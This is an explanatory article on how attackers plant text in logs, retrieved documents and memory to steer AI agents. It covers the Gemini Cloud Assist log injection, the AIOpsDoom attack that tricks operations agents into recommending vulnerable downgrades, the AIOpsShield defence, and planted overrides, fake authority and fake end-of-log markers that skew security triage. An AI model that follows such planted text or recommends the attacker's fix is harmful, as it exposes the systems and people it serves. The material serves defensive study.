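# Adversarial manipulation of the context that automated decision systems read

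## How attackers write into what an automated system reads

In a context manipulation attack, the attacker changes what an automated decision system reads without altering its software, so that the system works as intended but makes the decision the attacker wants. *Context* means everything the system reads when it makes a decision, including instructions, logs, retrieved documents, stored memory, messages, and sensor readings. Targets range from language models that investigate server faults to software that estimates the state of a power grid from its meters.

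Such attacks are possible because much of the context comes from outside the system. A web server logs what its visitors send, and a mail assistant reads email from strangers. Any part of the context whose content an outsider can set is an *attacker-writable channel*. Security engineers knew about this problem long before language models, mainly from log files.

### From a web request to an action

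When a browser requests a page, the web server adds a line to its access log. *Log Files*, a page in the manual for the widely used Apache web server, explains one such line field by field. The table lists each field and the party that supplies its value.

| Field | Value in the example | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Client address | 127.0.0.1 | The server, from the connection; it may belong to an intermediary |
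| Identity on the client's machine | absent | The client's machine; Apache calls it highly unreliable |
| User name | frank | The client; untrustworthy unless the login succeeded |
| Time | 10 October 2000, 13:55:36 | The server |
| Request line | GET /apache_pb.gif HTTP/1.0 | The client |
| Status code | 200 (success) | The server |
| Size of the reply | 2326 | The server |
| Referring page | a start page on another site | The client |
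| Browser name ("User-Agent") | Mozilla/4.08 | The client |

A sender can put false information in the last two fields. The browser name is whatever the sending program reports, and a short script can report anything. Senders can also influence fields they do not write. A request for a page that does not exist produces a genuine error code, so ten thousand such requests produce a surge of errors in the server's *telemetry* (the logs, metrics and request traces that a computer system records about itself).

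A language model equipped with tools may now read the log, a job that used to fall to an administrator or a statistics script. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that look after networks and IT systems. In a typical job, a service slows down after a software update, and the agent looks up recent changes, queries the logs, proposes a remedy such as undoing the update, and submits the remedy to checks before anything changes. The software around the model pastes the log results, including the sender's text, into the model's input beside the operator's instructions, and the model receives all of it as one run of text. The sender's text can then influence the diagnosis, the proposed remedy or, where the agent carries out its own proposals, the running service. The survey finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that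 only read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations.

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) documents an attack from start to finish on Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's commercial assistant for managing cloud services, which can summarise logs. Researchers at Tenable, a security company, put an instruction in the User-Agent field of a web request. The victim's service logged the instruction, and the assistant processed it when the victim asked about the logs. SecurityWeek reported that in the demonstration the assistant displayed a link to a phishing page, which imitates a login form to collect passwords. A general question about the latest activity was enough to make the assistant fetch the hostile entry, even if the victim wasn't looking at it.

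Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google declared it fixed in March 2025. According to the advisory, the assistant no longer renders clickable links in log summaries, which closes the phishing route. But the model still reads the same log text, and Tenable had also warned of unauthorised actions through services connected to the assistant, which removing links does not obviously prevent.

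### Forged lines and ordinary sentences

*Log injection* means placing chosen text in a log by sending input that the system records. The classic form relies on the fact that text logs commonly hold one event per line. An attacker who gets a line break into a recorded value can start a new line and fill it with an invented event. MITRE's *CWE-117*, a 2006 entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example. A program expects a number, receives a word instead, and logs the failure with the word quoted. If the attacker sends the word followed by encoded line breaks and a phrase in the log's format, the file shows a second event in which a user logs out, although that user did not log out.

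Human readers may then draw the wrong conclusion or blame an innocent party. Unexpected characters can also make the file unusable to parsers, the programs that split a log into fields, and a parser with a flaw of its own may execute commands hidden in an entry. The attack takes little skill. MITRE's *CAPEC-93*, from a companion catalogue of attack patterns, notes that adding entries is typically easier than removing them, and cites an early PayPal software toolkit that let remote senders put false payments into its log. According to OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, a crafted user name can make failed logins look successful in an audit log.

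Programmers have known the remedy for decades. They check the input against a list of acceptable forms, or they *escape* special characters, which means replacing them with visible codes that programs don't interpret as line breaks. Apache introduced escaping in its access logs to distinguish the client's strings from the server's. But a 2025 Apache advisory describes a logging configuration in which neither of two modules did the escaping, so an untrusted client could still insert escape characters.

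Escaping protects the boundary between log entries, but an attacker who writes for a language model doesn't need to break it. If a well-formed field contains a sentence addressed to whoever is investigating the fault, the model may treat that sentence as part of its task. SecureFlag's *Log Injection*, a training page for programmers, suggests restricting log messages to letters, digits and spaces. This is sound advice against forged lines, but an attacker can write instructions in plain English using only those characters. MITRE also recommends a stricter test, under which a field meant for colours rejects the word "boat", but nobody can draw up a short list of permitted browser names, search terms or error descriptions.

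### Commands and false facts

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the wider problem *indirect prompt injection* in *Not what you've signed up for*. The term means steering a language model through text it reads while working, rather than through its user's request. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that prompt injection, in which hostile input overrides a model's instructions, came from the model's own user. Greshake and colleagues showed that a third party with no access to the model could do it by leaving text where the model would retrieve it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications of their own. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on that page affected the model even when they were invisible to the user.

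They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so that processing untrusted text comes to resemble running untrusted code. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, similarly attributes the weakness to language models' readiness to interpret text as instructions. It adds that an indirect injection can override both the user's request and the developer's instructions.

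*May I have your Attention?* (2025) gives a compact formal version: a malicious string $x_{Adv}$ joins a trusted instruction $x_{Trusted}$ in the input, and the attacker chooses $x_{Adv}$ so that the model outputs a target string $y_{Target}$. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, extend the idea to everything an agent reads. At step $t$ the context is

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$$

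where $p_t$ is the user's prompt, $d_t$ external data such as web pages, $k$ fixed knowledge and $h_t$ the stored history. The model maps $c_t$ to probabilities over possible actions. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ of limited size to one or more components. Added to $p_t$ it is a direct prompt injection, added to $d_t$ an indirect one, and added to $h_t$ a memory injection. The hostile browser name belongs in $d_t$. *Context poisoning* covers the planting of false or steering content in any of these places, although MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* illustrates the term only with memory and chat threads.

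Planted content can work as a command or as a false fact, and MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* allows for both. In an example adapted from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), an employer has a model summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV. The candidate could inject a command by adding a line in white type that tells the model to recommend him, or a false fact by listing a degree he never took. The employer can at least state a rule against the command, which is that text in a CV is data and the model must not obey it. That rule doesn't help with the false degree, because the employer wants the model to take facts from the CV. Only evidence from elsewhere can settle whether the degree is real, so it is important to know the *provenance* of a piece of context, meaning where it came from and who could have written it.

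In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring tool output for imperative language, reasonably arguing that a service that returns data should not be issuing instructions. This check would miss a fake error message that names the wrong cause, because the message contains no instructions. Attackers have misled operations agents with this kind of false telemetry.

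Patlan and colleagues found another way around the separation of data from instructions. They marked external content as data for two web-browsing agents, told the agents not to execute it, and added safety guidelines. Both agents then rejected most simple injections from web pages. However, the markers did not cover the agents' stored context, which the agents trusted. The researchers planted steps there, including in one agent's task plan, where they could pass for the agent's own earlier work. These plan injections succeeded up to three times as often as comparable attacks through the prompt.

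### What an attacker can reach

Attackers differ in how much of the context they can write, and a defence that works against a weak attacker may be useless against a strong one. The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only send requests. Tenable's attacker had no account on the victim's system and could write in only one field, but could send as many requests as the service would accept.

An attacker who writes documents or messages has more options. He can publish a web page and promote it in search results, contribute to a code repository, or send an email that an assistant will process. MITRE notes that an attacker may tailor a document so that common queries retrieve it, which exposes many users to it without further effort. According to MITRE's *Thread*, one instruction planted in a conversation that several people share may affect all of them.

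An attacker who can write to an agent's memory gains persistence, because the planted text returns in later sessions. MITRE's *Memory* explains that this happens even after the page or message that carried the text has gone. Tampering with stored memory directly may not require privileged access, since Patlan and colleagues point out that agents often keep their memory on the user's own device or with an outside provider. They cite a publicly accessible database that exposed chat contexts and access keys of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. An attacker who can only send messages can also reach memory without breaking into anything, by using an injection that leads the agent to store the hostile text itself. On ElizaOS, a platform for agents that handle cryptocurrency, this technique poisoned a conversation history that several users shared and redirected transfers to the attacker's wallets.

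The most powerful attacker can alter the *system of record*, the authoritative store of a fact, such as the database that holds approvals. Looking up the fact no longer exposes the attacker, because the lookup returns the forged version. Such access usually brings other powers. Apache warns that anyone who can write to the directory where the server keeps its logs can almost certainly take over the account that starts the server, which is normally root, the account with full control of the machine. An intruder with that much control has little need to mislead a language model. Digital signatures can reveal later changes to a log, but not entries that were already false when the server signed them, such as a false browser name.

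### Two kinds of rule, two kinds of error

The damage planted text can do depends on the rule the system uses to choose an action from its context. A *proxy-based rule* relies on something observable in place of a fact the system cannot observe. For example, a doorman judges a guest's age by the birth date on an ID card, so a sixteen-year-old can get in with a borrowed card. A *conservative rule* withholds action, or takes a preset safe action, when the evidence is doubtful. Lift doors, for example, reopen when something interrupts the light beam between them. This prevents injuries, but it also lets a child hold the lift at the ground floor for as long as they keep a hand in the beam.

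The doorman's error was a harmful action, and the lift's was a harmful failure to act. Whether a rule is proxy-based or conservative doesn't always determine which of these errors it makes. SecureFlag describes a monitor that watches for failed logins on an account and resets after a successful one, which it treats as a proxy for the rightful owner getting in. An attacker who forges a successful login entry resets the monitor, so no alert goes out, and the proxy-based rule produces a harmful failure to act. A similar rule could produce a harmful action if a shop shipped goods whenever its log showed a payment, and an attacker added false payment entries of the PayPal kind.

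Some attackers want the inaction itself. Greshake and colleagues list denial of service, which makes the model useless to its user, among the aims of indirect injection. *Over-abstention* means withholding a legitimate action that should have gone ahead. An evaluation has to count it separately, because a system that refuses everything will score perfectly on any test that counts only harmful actions.

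### Attack success rate and adaptive attacks

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the system does what the attacker wanted. It depends heavily on what counts as success and who is attacking. Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted only if the agent both carried out a harmful action and concealed it from the user, so harmful actions, concealed or not, must have been at least as common. Successes continued at a roughly constant rate.

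A low success rate per attempt gives little protection when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.005$, two hundred attempts give about a 63% chance, and an attacker can send two hundred web requests in seconds. The formula is a rough guide because real attempts are not independent, since some wordings never work and attackers learn from failure. In tests by the US government's AI safety institute, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the testers repeated their attacks, according to Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning tools.

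Repeating the same attacks doesn't show how a defence would hold up against a determined opponent, who would study it and design new ones. An *adaptive attack* is an attack redesigned with knowledge of the defence it faces. NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example from its work on agent hijacking, its term for indirect injection against agents. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, resisted existing attacks far better than its predecessor had. When the testers developed new attacks specifically for the upgraded model, the success rate increased dramatically. The earlier result accurately measured resistance to a known list of attacks but was a poor guide to how the model would handle attacks designed for it.

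The same holds for defences added to a model. Testing a filter on a hundred known injections shows only whether it stops those hundred. An attacker with access to the filter can keep revising an injection, by hand or with an optimisation algorithm, until one gets through. *May I have your Attention?* applies this reasoning to defences that retrain a model to resist injected instructions, and breaks them with attacks tailored to the model's architecture. In a later post, NIST accordingly calls for evaluations that keep changing, and recommends competitions in which people attack real models and defences. Even a competition tests a defence only against the people who enter, and only for as long as it runs.

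## Operations agents misled by error messages in telemetry

An operations agent is a language model with tools that looks after running software. It does the work of on-call engineers, such as finding and repairing the fault when a shop's website goes down. Amazon and Microsoft now offer such agents, AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent, and *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for operations agents, cites both. The field is called AIOps, short for "AI for IT operations". In CyberWire's podcast interview *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), the security researcher Dario Pasquini traces the term to 2016, when it mainly meant using machine learning to detect anomalies. The newer agents also act on what they find. Pasquini says they hold administrator-level privileges, so they can install software or change how a network routes its traffic.

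In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied what an outsider could do with those privileges. Their attacker has no account on the system, knows nothing about the agent or its model, and can only use the public website. The team built a tool called AIOpsDoom that automates the attack, and a defence called AIOpsShield.

### From an alert to a repair

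An operations agent usually starts work when monitoring software raises an alert about the telemetry, for example because the number of "page not found" errors in a minute has passed a set limit. This rule is proxy-based, since it treats a burst of errors as a sign of a fault that the software can't observe directly. A user's complaint in a ticket system can also start the agent, and some agents run on a schedule and check for faults.

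The agent then investigates, using the metrics it requests first to decide what to read next, such as the logs of one service, or traces, which follow a single request through all the services that handle it. It can also run commands on the machines. Once it has settled on a *root cause*, the fault that explains the other symptoms, it submits a diagnosis and a fix. An engineer carries out the fix in some setups, while in others a second agent does so without a human checking it first.

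### Planting the explanation

AIOpsDoom first scans the target from outside to learn what software it runs. The attacker then picks a harmful fix for this software, such as downgrading the database to a version with a known security hole. Finally, a language model writes a sentence or two giving a plausible cause for the expected errors and presenting the harmful fix as the solution.

Outsiders cannot write the planted text into the telemetry directly, but they can cause errors, and programs tend to record an error together with the input that caused it because engineers need that input for debugging. AIOpsDoom lists the site's pages and forms and sends them faulty requests with the planted text in the fields it can alter. For example, it can ask SocialNet, a test application that imitates a social network, to follow a user whose name is the planted text. SocialNet then logs that it could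 not find this user, and the log entry includes the whole planted text where the name should be.

The faulty requests also raise the error count until it triggers the alert, which in the tests took 100 errors within 60 seconds. The attacker therefore causes the incident, has some influence over how it looks, and leaves an explanation in logs that the agent is likely to read. If the agent accepts the explanation and someone carries out the fix, the attacker returns to exploit the security hole. If the agent runs on a schedule, the attacker only has to plant the text and wait.

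Pasquini and colleagues followed one run on SocialNet action by action. The agent first checked metrics on network errors, dropped packets and memory use. In its fifth action, it fetched the web server's logs, which contained the planted text. It then reported that the server was too old for the site's encryption settings. It recommended an upgrade that could have installed anything, because it came from an online software source that the attacker had named.

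The agent also looked up the web server's exact version number, which the attacker had not supplied, and included it in its diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues report that agents often added such details. This weakens human approval as a safeguard, because the engineer sees a false diagnosis supported by correct facts about the company's system.

### An answer instead of an order

The planted text has two parts: a *lead*, which explains the errors, and a *body*, which gives the fix. Pasquini and colleagues call the technique *adversarial reward-hacking*. Ordinary reward hacking happens when a badly chosen reward lets a trained system collect it without doing the job. In the CyberWire interview, Pasquini gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the amount of dust it picks up, and learns to drop dust and collect it again. In the adversarial version, an attacker creates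 the shortcut by leaving a ready-made cause and fix for an agent whose job is to find them. The name is a little loose, since nobody rewards the agent during an incident. It would be just as accurate to say that the agent stops at the first answer that seems to fit.

In adversarial reward-hacking, the agent still investigates the alert and reports a cause and a fix, but it works from false evidence. An injected command, by contrast, is meant to replace the agent's task with another. A rule that treats such text as data and never as an instruction does not stop the false lead, just as it does not stop the false degree on the CV. But false evidence and commands overlap in practice. All the planted texts ended by recommending the fix. Some did so in the imperative, and the check for imperative language that Zhang and colleagues propose might have caught a few, but others gave the same advice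 as a plain statement.

To test how much the wording mattered, Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attack with ten standard injection triggers from public sources, such as opening phrases that tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions or that present the request as part of a novel or a game. They put each trigger in front of the harmful fix and ran it three times on SocialNet, using GPT-4o and the simpler of two agent designs. Adversarial reward-hacking had succeeded in all 15 runs of that setup, but none of the standard triggers succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures in 53.6% of runs, ignored the text in 42.9%, and ran out of time in 3.6%. Those percentages fit 28 runs (15, 12 and 1), but ten triggers run three times each should give 30, and the researchers don't account for the other two.

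Zero successes in about 30 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 10%. The comparison also favours the new technique somewhat, because AIOpsDoom tailored its texts to each application, while many of the triggers were old phrases meant for chatbots. The result therefore shows that generic commands fail against this agent, but not how well a command written for an operations agent would do. *LogJack* (2026) comes closer to testing that, on debugging agents.

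### The 180 trials

The main experiment used AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark that runs realistic applications on real infrastructure. Its three applications are SocialNet, AstronomyShop (an online shop), and HotelReservation (a booking site), each made up of many small services that call one another. The researchers tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools. Flash also supervises the workflow and can learn from past failures.

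The attacker wanted the agent to apply one of three harmful fixes: adding a malicious software source, rolling a service back to a vulnerable version, or weakening a security setting, for instance by switching health checks from encrypted to unencrypted connections. The researchers ran each of the 36 resulting combinations five times on freshly installed machines.

An attack counted as successful if the agent's proposed fix matched the attacker's, so the figures measure harmful recommendations rather than completed break-ins. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the two matched. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, although a sample of that size can't exclude an error rate of several per cent.

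The attack succeeded in 90% of runs on average. The breakdown by application and model below is based on the run-by-run results in the extended version of *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025). The last row shows how many log, metric or trace entries containing the planted text the tool produced per 100 requests.

| | SocialNet | AstronomyShop | HotelReservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 58 of 60 (97%) | 55 of 60 (92%) | 49 of 60 (82%) |
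| With GPT-4o | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| With GPT-4.1 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Entries with planted text per 100 requests | 75 | 5.5 | 22 |

The published counts of failed runs differ slightly. The success rates imply 18 failures, and the run-by-run results confirm this, with 2 on SocialNet, 5 on AstronomyShop and 11 on HotelReservation. But a chart that sorts the failures by reason shows 13 on HotelReservation, for a total of 20. The chart's percentages for HotelReservation (23.1, 30.8 and 46.2) correspond to 3, 4 and 6 runs out of 13, so the 13 is not just a misprinted label. If the chart is right, the success rate is 88.9% overall and 78% on HotelReservation, which does not change the conclusion.

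According to the chart, the agent recognised an attack in only four of the 20 runs where the attack failed. In nine others, the planted text never reached the agent. Four of those were on HotelReservation, one was on SocialNet, and four were on AstronomyShop, which produces a lot of telemetry that outsiders can't influence, making the agent less likely to come across the planted text. In the remaining seven, the agent read the text but gave it little or no weight. Six of those were on HotelReservation, where outsiders can only write into traces that record web addresses. Addresses can't contain spaces and many other characters, so the software replaces them with codes, which garbles the planted text.

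The amount of planted text seems to matter less than how readable it is. Only about one request in twenty left a usable entry on AstronomyShop, yet the attack did better there than on HotelReservation, where far more requests left a trace. Operators may gain very little from reducing the number of fields outsiders can fill if a few of the remaining fields still let them write clean sentences.

The attack also worked without an alert. When the researchers ran the most resistant combination, Flash with GPT-4.1, on a schedule, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs. With an alert for failed logins instead of missing pages, it succeeded in all ten runs on SocialNet. Existing injection detectors missed most of the planted texts. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none, and a research detector called DataSentinel flagged 15%.

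The applications had no real faults during the attacks, which probably helped the attacker because the only errors were the ones AIOpsDoom caused. The correct diagnosis was that somebody was sending junk requests, and agents reached it in about half of the runs with standard triggers. In a real outage, agents would also see evidence of the actual fault. That might make them less likely to accept the planted explanation, or more likely if the mix of errors confused them, and the 180 trials don't show which.

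### How far the result carries to newer models

Both models are old, with the GPT-4o version dating from August 2024 and the GPT-4.1 version from April 2025. The attack succeeded in 96% of runs with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1, from which Pasquini and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are safer. But most of this gap comes from HotelReservation, where the planted text was mangled. On the other two applications, the attack succeeded in 58 of 60 runs with GPT-4o and 55 of 60 with GPT-4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

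A limit on the number of actions may explain some of GPT-4.1's apparent resistance to attacks on HotelReservation. The researchers stopped every run after 35 actions and counted unfinished runs as failed attacks. With GPT-4.1, the Flash agent took 29 actions on average for two of the three harmful fixes there, so some of its runs may have hit the limit.

No published test appears to have rerun AIOpsDoom on models from 2026. *LogJack* comes closest, testing eight models from seven providers, but it uses its own attacks. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite the attack as an established risk without retesting it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) covers agents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running many services on shared machines. It says the most important next step is a benchmark that measures both usefulness and attack success.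 The 90% figure therefore describes two models that few companies would now choose for a new agent, and nobody knows how much lower, if at all, it would be for their successors.

People who build such systems have also been slow to account for this threat. Pasquini and colleagues reviewed the research on operations agents and found that all of it treated telemetry as trustworthy. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper about agents that investigate intrusions, still describes it as unusual in its field to assume that attackers write part of the telemetry. Pasquini and colleagues expected their attack to work on security assistants too, which *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examines.

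### Replacing what outsiders write

AIOpsShield is a *guard proxy*, software placed between a model and its inputs or outputs to filter them. It removes all text that outsiders could have written, without judging whether the text is hostile, on the assumption that an operations agent can work without it.

Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield identifies which parts of the telemetry outsiders can fill. It reuses the attack tool, which again sends requests to every page and form it can find, but with a unique marker string in place of the attack text. The marker then appears in the parts that outsiders can fill, so AIOpsShield collects all the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for it, including versions in different capitals or in base64, a common way of encoding text.

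For each kind of entry that contains the marker, AIOpsShield builds a template that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. It derives the template mechanically when the format is strict, as in most metrics and traces. For loosely worded log lines, a language model writes a regular expression, a pattern that a program can match against text. The model also names each variable part, such as "timestamp" or "username", and AIOpsShield treats the parts where the marker appeared as untrusted. Because real attackers won't limit themselves to characters like those in the marker, AIOpsShield first replaces it with random strings drawn from all printable characters. The regular expression must match five such variants, and if it doesn't, the model has to try again.

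While the agent is running, AIOpsShield intercepts telemetry before it reaches the agent and compares it with the templates. When an entry matches a template, AIOpsShield replaces each untrusted part with a neutral label and passes on the rest. For example, if an attacker plants a paragraph as the user name in a failed login, the agent receives a failed login by "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that 500 errors all involve one user or one browser. The original logs remain intact for human investigators.

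The setup phase produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks against agents protected by AIOpsShield, and none succeeded.

### What the defence rests on

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because AIOpsShield finds the writable fields with the same crawler and request generator that AIOpsDoom uses to fill them. In the retest, the attack could therefore hardly reach a field that the defence had not already found. The researchers also did not redesign the attack against AIOpsShield, so this was not an adaptive attack in the sense of the previous section. The test confirms that the replacement works on fields the scan has covered, but it gives no estimate of how many fields a scan misses.

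Pasquini and colleagues argue that gaps are unlikely if the operator does the setup thoroughly. The operator has the source code and can add pages that the crawler missed, while an attacker knows no more than the operator. This advantage lasts only as long as somebody keeps the scan up to date, because programmers add log messages with almost every release, and each new message may quote user input. A scan can also end before some input is logged. A nightly billing job might log a customer's name weeks after the customer typed it, and a scan that ended the same afternoon would miss the marker.

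Parsing can fail as well. The researchers acknowledge that the generated patterns can't be guaranteed to work on every input, and they suggest that a person check them. Some telemetry may also have no structure for a pattern to capture. As they describe it, AIOpsShield only changes entries that match a template, so any entry it doesn't recognise reaches the agent unaltered. A stricter version could hold back unrecognised entries, but in an outage this might keep the agent from seeing an error message that nobody has seen before, which is often the best clue.

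The rest of the defense depends on the claim that the agent doesn't need the text that outsiders write. To check this, the researchers ran the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 on twelve AIOpsLab tasks with real faults and no attack. The agent ran each task three times and succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. The researchers reasonably call the difference insignificant.

The test is weak evidence for the claim, though. Its twelve tasks involve only two kinds of fault, an unregistered database user and a service listening on the wrong network port, and neither is related to what visitors type. In five tasks, the agent failed every run, with or without the shield. Those five include all three tasks that asked for a diagnosis, so the test could not have detected any harm to diagnosis, the stage at which an agent would most need the missing text.

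The original text would matter for diagnosing some faults. Suppose a shop's search page crashes whenever the search term contains an apostrophe. Behind AIOpsShield, the agent sees that "Search#7", "Search#31" and "Search#64" crash the page while others don't, but it can't tell what the three have in common. If all the crashes came from one browser version, the consistent labels would help, because the crashes would share a label. When the labels hide the cause, an operator could let a human look at the original logs, but this would sacrifice the speed that made the agent attractive.

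Another approach is to keep the text and record where it came from. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the code around the model label everything the agent reads with a source and a trust level, and keep those labels when the agent summarises or stores the material. Later checks can then block an action that depends on untrusted input. They point out that if a summary takes on the lowest trust level of anything that went into it, one untrusted line makes the whole summary untrusted. This would be an acute problem for operations agents, because an investigation of a public website will nearly always include such a line. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, but that doesn't settle what an agent may do when only the untrusted part explains the fault.

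AIOpsShield does not cover attackers who reach the agent by other routes, such as installing a malicious tool for it to use. Pasquini and colleagues recommend further layers of defence against such attackers. In the CyberWire interview, Pasquini adds that operators should run the agent's actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage, and have a person confirm any high-stakes operation. A closed list of permitted actions would also limit the damage, whatever the agent had read.

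### Misleading telemetry without planted sentences

An attacker can also mislead a system through telemetry that contains no planted text. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that recommends software libraries according to how often they have worked for other users. An attacker submits false reports that secure libraries failed and a malicious one succeeded, and the agent begins to recommend the malicious library. Replacing free text with labels would not help, because the false information is in the success and failure values, which the agent needs. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for sources that contribute a suspicious share of the results, such as a single customer account behind 90% of the failures reported for one tool, and comparing the events that users' machines sent with those that arrived.

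Before anyone used language models as operations agents, researchers had demonstrated the general problem in network defenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Such a defender observes the state of a network and responds to intrusions by changing the network's configuration. An attacker can interfere with the defender's training (poisoning) or mislead the trained defender (evasion). *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko et al., 2019) showed that poisoning can work even when the attacker has no direct access to the defender's model and sees only part of the network.

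In much of the earlier research, attackers could change the defender's observations directly. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) objected in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* that in a real network this would mean tampering with traffic and logs, which encryption and other ordinary measures can prevent. They added that an attacker who could do it anyway would hardly need to fool the defender first. They considered it more realistic that attackers change what the defender observes by changing their own behaviour on the network, and they built FARLAND, a simulation framework in which researchers can train defenders against such attackers.

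Even so, these attackers start from a much stronger position than a visitor to a website. Pasquini and colleagues note that the attacker in the work of Molina-Markham and colleagues already runs a remote-control program on a machine in the target system, and that a 2025 study by Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas assumes a partly compromised system. AIOpsDoom needs no such access, partly because its target is a language model. The attacker can simply write down the conclusion the model should reach, rather than work out which behaviour will shift the decisions of a defender trained by reinforcement learning. AIOpsShield removes that written conclusion from the logs, but the agent it protects still reads how many errors occurred, on which pages and at what time. An outsider can influence all of these by choosing which requests to send.

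## Security assistants misled by the logs of an attack

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers for intruders. Its software gathers logs from across the network into a searchable store called a SIEM (security information and event management) and raises an alert when an event matches a detection rule. In *alert triage*, an analyst takes a first look at each alert and closes it or escalates it for a fuller investigation. Language models now do some of this work, and they also summarise incidents and recommend responses.

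Analysts face tens of thousands of alerts a day, almost all of them harmless, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026). Closing an alert is the riskier choice because nobody may ever look at it again. The researchers gave five common agent designs 1,247 alerts from a staged four-day attack, with no planted text. The agents wrongly closed 40% to 70% of the alerts that belonged to the attack. Four of the five designs closed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches for related activity found nothing.

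These error rates come from a narrow sample. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web errors that no harmless activity in the sample had triggered. A fixed rule that escalated both kinds would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Still, the test shows that agents can miss many attacks even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Researchers who test planted text have to subtract those misses to measure how many the text caused.

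### Evidence written by the intruder

An operations agent often does not need the text that visitors send, so AIOpsShield can replace it with labels. But in a security investigation, that text may be the main evidence. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker puts database commands into a web address or form, hoping the site's database will run them. The logged address proves the attack because it contains the commands. If a label replaces the address, the log shows only that somebody requested a page.

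An intruder can try to hide an attack by adding a sentence addressed to the model to the same request. *Poisoning the Watchtower* points out that the intruder needs no separate way to deliver this sentence, because the defender's own logging stores it with the attack. Malware authors have already tried something similar. Nakajima's *The Dark Side of Autonomy* cites a malware sample, described by the security company Check Point in 2025, that contained text telling AI analysis tools to report that they had found no malware.

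A successful deception may be hard to spot afterwards. For *The Weight of Evidence*, Wilson built a triage agent at Microsoft and altered one piece of evidence per trial. A single field under the attacker's control could change the agent's verdict while its reasoning stayed coherent, so the work would look good to a supervisor who read the reasoning.

### Which planted text works

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang compared four classes of planted text:

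- A *direct override* orders the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry harmless.
- A *persona hijack* claims to come from somebody with authority, such as the SOC's administrator.
- *Context manipulation* imitates the structure around the log, for instance with a false end-of-log marker followed by a finished verdict.
- An *obfuscated payload* is an instruction with a prefix that makes it look encoded.

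The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on three tasks: labelling an entry as benign or malicious, summarising it, and recommending a response. Each combination of class, task and defence used 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks. They added the planted text to one field that an attacker could write to in each of those 120. The table gives the share of attack entries on which the text succeeded, first with no defence and then with the model's answers restricted to fixed labels or prewritten sentences.

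| Planted text | Labelling | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| Persona hijack | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Context manipulation | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Obfuscated payload | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Direct overrides, the best-known kind of injection, barely worked. Pasquini and colleagues similarly had no success with stock phrases against operations agents. This was a change from earlier research: a simple simulated analyst that the team based on published results had predicted that overrides would succeed 92% of the time on undefended labelling. The zero success rates for obfuscated payloads mean less, because the text was a plain override with an unusual prefix and was not really encoded.

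False authority and imitated structure did work, and which worked better depended on the task. Imitated structure changed only 17% of labels but spoiled 96% of summaries. A summary gives the model more ways to go wrong, and Pandey and Bhujang counted an attack as successful if the summary left out the intrusion, played it down or judged it harmless. When they counted only explicit "benign" labels in the same summaries, the rate was 0%. That count is probably too low, since the one summary they quote calls the traffic benign. But monitoring software that only looked for a false label would evidently miss most of these failures.

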